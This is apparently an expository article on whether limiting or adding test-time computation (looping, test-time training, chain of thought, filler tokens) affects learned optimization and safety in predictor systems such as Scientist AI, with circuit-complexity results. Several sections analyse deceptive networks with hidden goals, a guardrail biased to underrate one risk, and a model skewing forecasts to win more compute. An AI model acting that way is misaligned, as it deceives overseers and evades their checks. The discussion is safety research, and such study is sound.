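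*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that restarting the descent and keeping the candidate with the lowest energy is best-of-N with the energy as the scorer. It also describes a way to make a learned objective easier to check. To place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, designers can train an energy function on a single constraint and then add up one copy for each row, column and diagonal. They can test the small function exhaustively, and they know how the total is composed. The method suits problems that divide into known constraints, but few open questions about the world divide this way.

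**Test-time training** changes some of the network's weights while it reads the input. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict each token of a long document and take a gradient step on its errors about every 1,000 tokens, or about 128 times in a document of 128,000 tokens. An outer training process chooses the starting weights so that predictions are good after these updates. A model with 3 billion parameters benefited from longer documents in the same way as a model with full attention, and ran 2.7 times as fast as that model on the longest documents.

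The designers wrote both the update rule and the objective, which is ordinary next-token prediction. But each step changes millions of weights, and no one can read what the model has stored in them. The updated weights are also a form of memory, so a system like Scientist AI, which is supposed to keep no memory between queries, would have to discard them after each answer.

In a related design, individual layers have their own small objective. As each token arrives, each of these layers takes a gradient step that trains a small network to produce one learned list of numbers, the value, from another, the key. Researchers had usually described this as memorization. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, reversed the sign of the step, so that each update made the memorization worse, and retrained the models from scratch. Perplexity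 on text improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19, and accuracy on images rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. In models trained the normal way, extra steps at test time improved the memorization but worsened performance on the actual task.

Liu and colleagues showed that these layers are equivalent to a form of attention. Training can compensate for a reversed sign by reversing the learned values, so the layer mixes information between tokens equally well with either sign. Someone reading the code would see an explicit update rule and objective but would still misunderstand what the loop does. This analysis does not extend to the method of Tandon and colleagues, where the inner objective is the task itself.

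| System | Update rule | Objective | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on a stated likelihood | Designers | Designers | Everything |
| Learned update rule | Training | Designers, sometimes with learned terms | Estimates and scores, but not the reason for a step |
| AlphaGo's tree search | Designers | Rules of Go, plus a learned estimate | Positions and ratings, but not the reason for a rating |
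| Energy-based transformer | Designers | Training | Predictions and energies, but not the reason for an energy |
| Test-time training on next-token prediction | Designers, with learned starting weights | Designers | The loss, but not the meaning of the changed weights |
| Test-time training on keys and values | Designers | Designers on paper, training in effect | The written loss, which can mislead |
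| Search learned within a forward pass | Training | Training | Nothing directly |

### Whether supplied search replaces learned search

The toy model alone does not imply that explicit search weakens the incentive to learn search. If designers supply s bits of search to every situation, the total becomes (P − f(x)) / N + x + s. Since s does not depend on x, the amount of learned search that maximizes the total stays the same. The incentive falls only if extra optimization has diminishing returns, for instance because 100 bits are enough to solve the task and the designers have already supplied them.

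The closest experiment is in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which trained transformers to predict the next observation in artificial sequences. In the simplest sequences, each observation is the previous one multiplied by a matrix that the network has to infer. A network with a single layer of simplified attention learned to perform, almost exactly, one step of gradient descent on its prediction error over the sequence so far. In deeper networks, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it would after one optimization step per layer. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later proved that training leads to the one-step algorithm under certain conditions on the data.

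The 2023 team then built a layer that solves the whole least-squares problem at once. A network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one solver layer predicted better than a seven-layer transformer, so the built-in solver made several layers of learned optimization unnecessary. The ordinary layer still learned to pair each observation with the one before it, and these pairs were the data that the solver fit.

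This supports the claim for one narrow kind of optimization, fitting a linear model to a sequence, but it is weaker evidence about large networks, which have many other layers where search could develop. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) put a similar solver into every block of language models with up to a billion parameters. The solver can run for more iterations on harder inputs, and the models reached lower perplexity than transformers of the same basic design. Each solver minimizes a squared error that the designers wrote, but training determines the keys and values that go into it. The network could therefore combine many solved subproblems into a larger computation that none of the written objectives describes.

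Networks shift work onto an optimizer when training allows it. The encoder of Kim and colleagues did this because its loss reflected what the refinement steps would later correct.

A value network like AlphaGo's is trained to predict the eventual winner from a position, and its loss does not depend on how good the surrounding tree search is. If looking a few moves ahead inside the network makes the prediction more accurate, training reinforces it as strongly as it would without the search. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, strengthens this effect by training the network to predict which moves the tree search will favour. Leela Chess Zero uses the same approach, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead within its network's forward pass.

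Training the network through the loop, as energy-based transformers do, could reduce this incentive, but it gives up some control over the objective. Hubinger and colleagues note that a network trained directly to predict the base objective has to be accurate even where an error would happen to produce a good action. An energy function trained through the descent steps does not need this accuracy, because any landscape that leads to good final predictions will do. Neither method determines how the learned objective behaves on questions unlike those in training, where a longer search can exploit its errors most.

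## The argument for a fixed budget per answer

The safety case for limiting the computation behind each answer has three premises:

1. A network that chooses its answers to serve a goal must do more computation than one that only predicts.
2. On a tight budget, that extra computation makes predictions less accurate, so training removes it.
3. Looping, refining or reasoning at length loosens the budget.

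If all three hold, extra test-time compute makes room for internal optimization. The researchers behind Scientist AI endorse only part of this argument.

### What the Scientist AI researchers claim

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues used the second premise to address the worry that one of the world model's theories could explain the data well while also encoding a hidden goal. They expect such a theory to have low posterior probability. Stating the goal makes the theory longer, which lowers its prior. Because computation is limited, using some of it to plan for the goal also makes other predictions worse, which lowers the likelihood.

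Suppose the goal takes ten extra bits to state and lowers the probability that the theory gives to each of 1,000 observations by 1%. The prior penalty is a factor of 1,024 and the likelihood penalty is a factor of about 23,000, for a combined factor of about 24 million. A hidden goal that did not reduce accuracy would incur only the prior penalty. Bengio and colleagues add that this threat needs more research.

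Limited computation also affects which ordinary theories a network ends up using. The equations of quantum physics take too much computation to apply to large molecules, so a network that relied on them would predict badly, and the approximate rules of chemistry would work better. According to the 2025 paper, the same pressure should disadvantage any theory that needs more computation than the data require. More computation per answer would reduce that disadvantage for both useful and harmful theories.

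The limited budget in this argument covers network size, training time and run-time computation. Bengio and colleagues propose letting the network run for a variable time per answer rather than a fixed number of steps. Their rule against memory between queries allows this. Two identical queries must give the same result, but the network may use recurrence within a query if it resets before the next one.

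A refinement loop of 20 passes obeys the rule if the whole loop counts as one query, but not if each pass does. Bengio and colleagues warn that feeding the network's outputs and new observations into the next query would turn it into an agent. A refinement loop also feeds outputs back, though without new observations. The allowance for recurrence favours counting the whole loop as one query, but a hidden process could then build up its state over 20 passes instead of one.

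The 2025 paper also argues that more computation in training makes answers more trustworthy. The training objective has a single optimum, the correct conditional probability, provided that the question does not assume something impossible. A network at that optimum has no freedom to slant its answers, and a larger network and more synthetic examples bring the answers closer to it. This need not contradict the argument from scarcity, because it does not imply that running a given network for longer will also bring its answers closer to the optimum.

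The two arguments apply to opposite extremes. A network with very little computation has none to spare for a hidden plan, and a perfectly trained network makes no errors that could serve one. Real networks have some spare computation and make some errors, so the risk could rise with computation before it falls, though neither argument shows where it would peak.

### Goals that cost almost nothing to serve

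Planning takes computation, but following a stored habit takes very little. For example, a network could lower its estimate of harm by two percentage points whenever a question mentions a certain company. This rule needs one comparison and one subtraction, and a single forward pass can apply thousands of such rules. The first premise is therefore false for behaviour that serves a goal by habit.

Habits tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and a system trying to escape human control would meet many of those. The premise is more plausible for flexible pursuit of a goal. But a habit can do serious damage where the questions are predictable. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block another AI system's action if the estimated risk is too high. A guardrail repeatedly answers the same kind of question, so a stored tendency to underrate one risk would affect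 every request involving that risk.

Training on prediction should remove a tendency that causes errors on questions with known outcomes. It constrains answers less on questions whose outcomes never appear in the data, and on self-fulfilling forecasts. If publishing a 5% chance of a bank run keeps depositors calm, and publishing a 90% chance starts a run, both forecasts can be accurate. A network could give either one without losing accuracy, however small its budget.

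The 2025 paper suggests addressing this problem by asking for predictions on the assumption that nobody will see them. Critics object that such a prediction describes a slightly different world and will be less accurate about the real one. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues changed the approach so that the network predicts what would happen after each possible forecast. The scaffold, which is the code that people write around the network, then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by rules that people can audit.

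### The debate over minimal circuits

A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, so it does a fixed amount of computation, much like a forward pass. The minimal circuit for a task solves it with the fewest gates. If even minimal circuits can be deceptive, a tight budget cannot guarantee safety.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, had argued that the shortest program for a hard task might well be deceptive. A few lines can describe a powerful optimizer with a simple goal, and the optimizer would perform well in training if being selected helped it pursue that goal later. He conjectured that the fastest program would not be deceptive, because a deceptive program spends time checking whether it is still in training and deciding whether to cooperate. Removing the check and always cooperating would give a smaller circuit that performs equally well in training.

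Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a conditional counterexample:

1. Suppose that for some family of tasks, the cheapest solution is to learn from the data supplied and then run the resulting policy. "Classify this image, given these labelled examples" may be such a task.
2. Suppose that for at least one task in the family, this learning produces a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the family into one large task that starts by picking a member at random.
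4. The minimal circuit for the large task then contains the learning procedure, and it behaves deceptively whenever the bad member comes up.

The gate limit applies to the whole circuit, but it does not make the learning procedure inside search for policies that use little computation. The learning procedure that uses the least computation may be one that searches for simple policies, which are the ones Christiano was worried about. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation might be part of a solution but cannot be all of it.

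One commenter noted that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any property, so the argument depends on the first two suppositions. Another commenter doubted the first supposition. People use machine learning because they cannot write down the solution directly, but a minimal circuit is the smallest that exists, whether or not anyone could find it, so it could simply contain the finished policies and a rule for choosing among them.

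Hubinger replied that stored answers take up more space as the family grows, while a learning procedure stays the same size. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a table of answers has about a million entries, and with 40 it has about a trillion. If each entry takes one gate, a learning procedure of 100 million gates would be larger than the first table but far smaller than the second. The commenter agreed that tables fail for large families, but expected the best circuit to combine good shortcuts rather than search for a fixed objective.

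Inference networks resemble the case in Hubinger's first supposition, since they have to draw conclusions from new data with each question. The small transformers of von Oswald and colleagues learned to do this by running gradient descent within a single pass, so their fixed budget did not prevent learned optimization. However, they were minimizing prediction error, as training did. Those experiments are evidence that search can achieve accuracy with little compute, but they do not support the second supposition.

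Ordinary training also differs from a search for minimal circuits because it does not penalize a network for using more layers. A hidden plan is therefore penalized only for the accuracy lost by making room for it. That penalty may be large on a hard question, but on an easy one, a network that has its answer by layer 20 of 60 has 40 layers to spare. Stopping once the answer settled might leave less spare computation on easy questions than a fixed budget does, provided that a hidden process could not delay the stop.

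### Spare computation and the incentive to use it

Looping adds steps without adding weights. If designers train a network with 50 steps and each step still improves its predictions, diverting one to another purpose makes the predictions worse. Once accuracy levels off, steps can be diverted without reducing it. In one test by Mittal and colleagues, the error rate was slightly higher after ten steps than after five, so on that test the last five steps could have served another purpose without any loss of accuracy. Steps that designers add only after training are a greater concern, because no training update has penalized what the network does in them.

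But spare computation does not create an incentive to pursue a goal, and the 2026 design relies mainly on consequence-invariant training to avoid creating one. The requirement applies to the choice between saved versions of the network as well as to training updates. For example, designers may not keep the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, because a version that nudged events towards its forecasts would do well on that test.

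Bengio (2025) gives a more worrying example in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. A network trained to reduce its future errors might bias its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power. Training must therefore also ignore benefits of this kind that the network merely anticipates. LawZero contrasts this approach with that used for current assistants, which become sycophantic because developers train them to please users.

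Under the restriction in the 2026 paper, no signal may flow back through the effects of a released answer, either when training updates the weights or when the system refines a prediction at run time. The system may run a loop that improves the prediction's fit to existing data, but not one that tries several answers and moves the prediction towards the one with the best expected effects.

The formal definition is a symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a network and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line at random, and the network's forecasts influence the odds. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged. A network with this symmetry cannot steer the marker to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally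 towards −5. It could still steer the marker to zero, which the swap leaves in place. The paper requires the symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained network will make lopsided errors anyway.

Some critics think the 2025 proposal separates agents from predictors too sharply. A network that rates chess moves becomes a player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. Defenders reply that training a network to win makes its outputs depend on how opponents will respond, while training it to rate moves accurately does not make its ratings depend on how people will use them. This is a good reply for the network alone, but it does not show that the network is safe in every system people might build around it.

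Another objection is that if consequence-invariant training yields less ability per unit of computation, developers who need a certain level of ability will use more computation to reach it. They might then restore the spare capacity that a tight budget was meant to remove.

### The 2026 safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous network by accident. Bengio and colleagues offer a bound on that probability. The designers first name a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail withholds any answer whose release, by the network's own estimate, would raise the risk of H too much. A network counts as dangerous if its use behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so doubling a small probability adds about 0.69. The theorem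 states:

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

Suppose we sort randomly initialized networks into groups with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a group. The probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, that bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

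The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the result depends on R and C being small. The paper argues informally that they are, and acknowledges that neither can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous networks with similar losses would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good, a random player makes 100 good moves in a row with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If each error occurred in 1% of networks, independently of the others, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of networks would make all 10,000.

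But the same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. One learned tendency to underrate emotional dependence could cause all 10,000 errors, and if 1% of networks had it, at least 1% of networks would be dangerous. The paper calls its figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Still, the bound is reassuring only if harmful errors rarely have a common cause. Internal optimization towards H would be a common cause because it would bias every relevant answer in the same direction.

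Learned search could also increase C. The paper accepts that training might favour dangerous networks indirectly, through ordinary features such as capability or coherence. If search improves predictions, training will favour networks that search, and a larger share of those may be dangerous. The paper argues that nothing in training is directed towards H, so any link between these features and danger would be accidental. This is a reasonable argument against any particular harmful objective, but it does not give a value for C.

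The safety case also assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe enough behind the guardrail, and that nobody has tampered with the prior or the data. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, or interactions between several predictors.

### Does the bound cover repeated computation?

The theorem applies to a loop within a single query as well as to one pass, because it treats a predictor as a function from questions to probabilities. The paper explicitly includes predictions that average over several explanations. The formula does not include the amount of computation per answer, but a network with more passes can represent more functions, including harmful ones, so R and C may both change with the length of the loop.

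The loop must also be the same in training and in use. If designers train a network with five passes and later run it with fifty, they are using a different function from the one training selected, and they would need a separate argument that R and C are small for it. Random sampling raises a smaller problem, because the definition requires one fixed probability per question. The system could meet that requirement by using the same random numbers each time.

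Applying the guardrail to many questions requires a further assumption, because it checks only one answer at a time. The 2026 paper notes that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose each of 1,000 answers is allowed to raise the log-odds of H by 0.01. If they all do and the increases add, the total is 10, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Designers could instead divide a total allowance among the answers. For example, a total limit of 0.1 over 1,000 answers would allow 0.0001 for each. They would have to know the number of answers in advance and show how the increases combine.

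The guarantee does not cover agents that people build from the predictor, for example by having the scaffold turn the predictor's answers into actions and report the results in the next query. The network would still have no memory of its own, but the queries would record its past actions. The 2025 paper warns that a hidden agent could work out its situation from a query, and suggests leaving out any reference to the AI or stating that the AI is disconnected from the world. Both precautions are hard to take when the queries must report the results of the system's earlier actions.

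## What a fixed-depth network can compute and what extra steps add

A fixed compute budget limits what a network can do only if some computations do not fit in one forward pass. Complexity theorists have studied which computations do not fit by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. Their results apply to both prediction and planning, so they are relevant to whether a limit on steps would restrict a hidden planner more than an honest predictor.

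### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit turns a string of bits into a yes-or-no answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. Threshold circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of sequential steps needed to evaluate the circuit in parallel.

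Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists classify problems by how circuit size and depth must grow with the input length n. In the classes below, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

- TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at constant depth, however long the input is. Counting, multiplying and sorting are all in TC⁰.
- NC¹ allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow with log n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels.
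- P contains everything that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows as a power of n. Its circuits can be as deep as their size allows.

TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, which lies inside P. Most theorists believe that all three differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that even whether TC⁰ equals P is still open.

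### Why a transformer stays within TC⁰

The theorems apply to transformers that have a fixed number of layers, read inputs of any length n, and store each number in O(log n) bits, which is enough to number the tokens and average over them. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that such a network can solve only problems in TC⁰.

The proof replaces each operation in the network with a small circuit. Multiplying by learned weights, adding constants and applying a simple nonlinear function all take constant depth. Attention averages numbers from up to n tokens, which majority gates can do at constant depth because they accept any number of inputs. If one layer needed a circuit 50 gates deep, a 60-layer network would need one 3,000 gates deep, whether the input had 100 tokens or a million, because a longer input only makes the circuit wider.

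Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a constant number of bits per number, the network is limited to AC⁰, the same class without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot compute whether most of their input bits are 1. Unlimited precision would make the network more powerful, but no real computer provides it.

These theorems are about yes-or-no questions, but they also apply to an inference network, because each binary digit of a probability is the answer to one. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers train efficiently on huge datasets because they process all tokens at once, and any other architecture built for that kind of training will probably have similar limits.

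### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five numbered cups stand in a row, someone rearranges them several times, and a network must work out the final order from the list of rearrangements. The cups have 120 possible permutations, and the result depends on the order of the moves. If a coin lies under the first cup, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 takes it to position 3, while the same swaps in the opposite order take it to position 2. A network therefore cannot solve the task by counting how often each move occurs.

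The obvious method keeps a running result. With eight permutations, it composes the first two, adds the third, and so on, which takes seven compositions in sequence. But neighbouring moves can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same, so a tree also works:

| Level | Results after this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Moves 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 |
| 2 | Moves 1–4 and 5–8 |
| 3 | Moves 1–8 |

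The tree still contains seven compositions, but they take only three rounds. Composing 1,024 permutations takes 1,023 steps in sequence but only ten levels in a tree. Each composition is a lookup in a table of 120 × 120 entries, so each level has constant depth and the task is in NC¹.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing a list of permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, because every NC¹ problem can be rewritten as such a list. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose these lists at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Such circuits can compose lists of permutations of four or fewer objects.

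A network with enough layers can compose a list of permutations up to a given length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, describe a transformer that composes up to n permutations with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. With this design, 17 layers are enough for 8 permutations, 32 layers for 64, and 80 layers for about 262,000.

They also trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of even permutations of five objects, and recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. With 6 to 24 layers, each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. The fitted line gives a length of about 23 for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Widening the network helped far less. At 6 layers, each doubling of the width added about seven positions, so an eightfold increase raised the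 length from about 9 to about 30.

This is good evidence that training can find the tree, or something equally shallow. But the networks were trained only on this task, with abundant data, and a language model that is trained on such a task only occasionally may not learn to use its layers as well.

### Written steps

With chain of thought, a transformer can write down the running result after each permutation, so each forward pass needs only one lookup and the example takes seven written results. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) showed that the same approach works for dynamic programming, which splits a problem into overlapping subproblems. The transformer writes the answer to each subproblem after the answers it depends on. The paper also showed that writing out steps lets a transformer solve a modular arithmetic problem that it probably cannot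 solve at every length if it answers immediately.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the effect of the number of steps. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer can solve with t written tokens, and TIME(t) those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in t steps. Up to constant and logarithmic factors:

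TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side comes from a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, which moves a head along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token that the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up all past moves to find where the head is, looks for the most recent step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. A fixed number of layers can do this. The right side has a square because every new token attends to all earlier ones.

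The imitation needs somewhat idealized attention, which weights the best-matching tokens equally and ignores all others. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a token cannot attend to itself, and that each layer can normalize a selected part of the hidden state. The upper limit holds without these assumptions. For different lengths of reasoning, the results are:

- With about log n tokens, a transformer gains little or nothing over answering immediately.
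- With about n tokens, it can simulate any finite-state machine, which includes composing permutations.
- With about n² tokens, it can decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another.
- With any number of tokens that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

The first result holds, even though the tree also needs only about log n levels, because so few tokens allow only a moderate number of possible texts. With ten symbols and three tokens, for example, there are 1,000 possible chains of thought. A shallow circuit can test all of them at once by checking whether each token is the one the transformer would have produced at that point, then take the answer from the chain that passes. When the number of tokens is proportional to log n, the number of chains is a power of n, so the procedure stays within TC⁰.

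*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that a constant-depth transformer can evaluate any circuit with T gates in T written steps, by writing the value of one gate at each step. This needs only constant precision and hidden states whose length grows with log n, where n is the input length. If the number of steps is a fixed power of n, hidden states that grow faster than log n make the transformer strictly more powerful.

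They also trained shallow transformers to add numbers modulo 7. The networks did well on sequences of moderate length without written steps, but written steps made them much more accurate, especially on long sequences. Threshold circuits can do this addition at constant depth, so written steps can help even on problems inside TC⁰.

In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran prove a finer result without relying on any unproved conjecture. Once transformers have at least n steps, slightly more steps always let them solve new problems. For example, transformers with n^1.01 steps can solve some problems that no transformer can solve with a number of steps proportional to n.

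The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, by which Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Translating between transformers and Turing machines loses efficiency, so the theorem alone shows only that transformers can solve more problems with t⁹ steps than with t. Le and colleagues use a proof by contradiction to show that a smaller increase also helps. They suppose that a small increase in steps adds nothing, then lengthen the inputs with blanks to show that the next small increase would add nothing either, and so on up to t⁹, which contradicts the earlier result.

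### Padding tokens and looped layers

Written steps are slow because each token has to wait for the one before. A faster alternative is to append padding tokens, blank symbols that give the network more positions to compute in. They are all present from the start, so the network processes them in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰ when the number of padding tokens grows as a power of n. Padding thus lets the network solve every problem that constant depth allows, but it does not add depth.

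Looping does add depth. To compose n permutations, the construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then applies nine final layers, so eight permutations take three repetitions. The same weights work at any length, whereas the 17-layer network above must be built for a particular range of lengths.

Finding a route through a network of one-way links works similarly. The first loop starts from a table of the direct links between points. Each loop then marks one point as connected to another if the first can reach some third point that leads to the second. The maximum route length doubles with each loop, so ten loops cover routes of up to 1,024 links. A fixed stack of 32 layers is enough for 128 points.

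However, the construction uses one padding token for every combination of three points. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for the two billion points that 80 layers would allow, so depth is no longer the limiting factor.

A padded network that loops about (log n)^d times can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, which are those that threshold circuits can solve with depth of that order. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) extends this to networks with constant precision, which match circuits that have the same depth but no majority gates. Allowing any fixed power of log n gives the class NC, the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly.

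| Extra computation | What the network can solve | Permutation lists of every length? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part or all of TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| Padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| About log n written tokens | Problems within TC⁰ | No, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ |
| About log n loops, with padding | Exactly TC¹ | Yes |
| About n written tokens | At least anything a Turing machine can do in n steps | Yes |
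| A power of n written tokens | Exactly P | Yes |

Loops do more than the same number of written tokens because each loop updates the hidden state at every position. In the example with eight permutations, the first loop produces four intermediate results at once, while one written token can record only one. The theorems do not show whether trained looped networks make good use of this.

### Experiments with meaningless tokens

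In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a network can learn to use blank tokens, written as dots between the question and the answer. They trained a small four-layer transformer on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and without carrying. The items 10, 73 and 27 do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. Twelve items form 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so each dot can hold the sum of one pair, and the next layer can look for a third item that brings that sum to zero.

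The network learned the task for six items with or without dots. For twelve items, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many passes over the data. Pfau and colleagues also retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, so the hidden states at the dots held useful intermediate results.

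The network had difficulty learning to use the dots. Half of the training examples spelled out the pair sums in place of dots, and without those examples the network did no better than when it answered immediately. Examples of more natural reasoning, where each step depended on the result of an earlier one, did not help in eight of nine runs. Dots cannot substitute for that kind of reasoning because information passes from one dot to the next only through the layers. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots on standard question-answering and mathematics tests.

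Larger models now benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 short chains of equations. In one example, ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. Inserting dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Scrambled sequences helped less, and tokens placed before the question did not help.

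Brauer and colleagues traced the computation in the hidden states. In DeepSeek, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as in a single pass without dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to let the model do more computation at the same depth, as the theorems predict. An automated method recovered the hidden intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, so the computation could be inspected on these simple tasks.

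A fixed budget that limits only the number of loops or written statements does not limit this kind of parallel computation, so designers would also have to count uninformative filler tokens. Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason, often produced its own filler when told not to reason in words, and its accuracy improved.

### The hardness of inference and planning

Exact Bayesian inference is much harder than composing permutations. If a fair coin sets each of the n variables in a logical formula to true or false, and N of the 2ⁿ combinations make the formula true, its probability is N/2ⁿ. For example, "rain or sprinkler" is true in three of the four combinations, so its probability is 3/4. A program that computed such probabilities exactly could therefore count the solutions of any formula. This makes exact inference #P-hard, which means at least as hard as that counting problem.

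Computing posteriors is just as hard. Suppose a witness flips one more coin and reports whether the formula is true if it lands heads, or whether all n variables are true if it lands tails. Given the report "true", the posterior probability of heads is N/(N + 1), where N is the number of solutions to the formula. This is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. Even an estimate accurate to within 0.2 would therefore reveal whether a solution exists, and deciding that is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

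So unless P equals NP, no practical number of written steps gives even roughly correct posteriors for every question. Inference networks can succeed because most questions they receive are very different from this worst case. Where they fall short, extra steps may help with some questions but not all.

A Markov decision process is a set of states with actions, where each action earns a reward and leads to new states with known probabilities. Planning in such a process is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and that any other problem in P can be translated into it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) cite a 1987 result which implies that shallow circuits cannot do this planning if standard conjectures hold. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

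That inference holds for long plans in large, uncertain environments. Shorter plans may still fit. A standard method repeatedly updates an estimate V(s) of the total future reward from each state s:

V_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_k(s′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and γ discounts later rewards. All states can be updated in parallel, but each round needs the results of the previous one. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the largest error below 1% of its starting value, and with γ = 0.99 it takes 459. If a network needed three layers per round, 60 layers would allow 20 rounds, which would reduce the error to about 12% of its starting value when γ is 0.9.

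When the outcome of every action is certain, checking whether a goal can be reached is the route-finding problem above, which takes only about log n loops. A hidden planner that only needed to find a route to its goal would gain a great deal from a few loops. Planning under uncertainty is harder. A long chain of written steps can solve it, but if NC and P differ, a network can't solve it in general when the number of loops is limited to a power of log n.

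Deciding what follows from a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is also P-complete, and a system that explains its predictions would often have to do this kind of reasoning. Designers therefore cannot use the theorems to choose a number of steps that allows long deductions in general but rules out planning. A tight limit on depth would make both harder, and how a network uses its depth depends on training.

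### The conjectures behind these results

The results about what extra steps make possible are explicit constructions, so they do not depend on conjectures. Most impossibility results do depend on conjectures, usually that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ or that NC differs from P. If TC⁰ equaled NC¹, a constant-depth transformer with enough padding could compose arbitrarily long lists of permutations.

In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in the same field. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved it with a faster algorithm. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) later gave another refutation.

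None of the theorems in this section assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hardness results for inference and planning rely on translations between problems, which remain valid. But both new algorithms count solutions as well as find them, and exact inference is hard because it requires counting. In principle, the algorithms can therefore compute some exact probabilities faster than researchers had thought possible.

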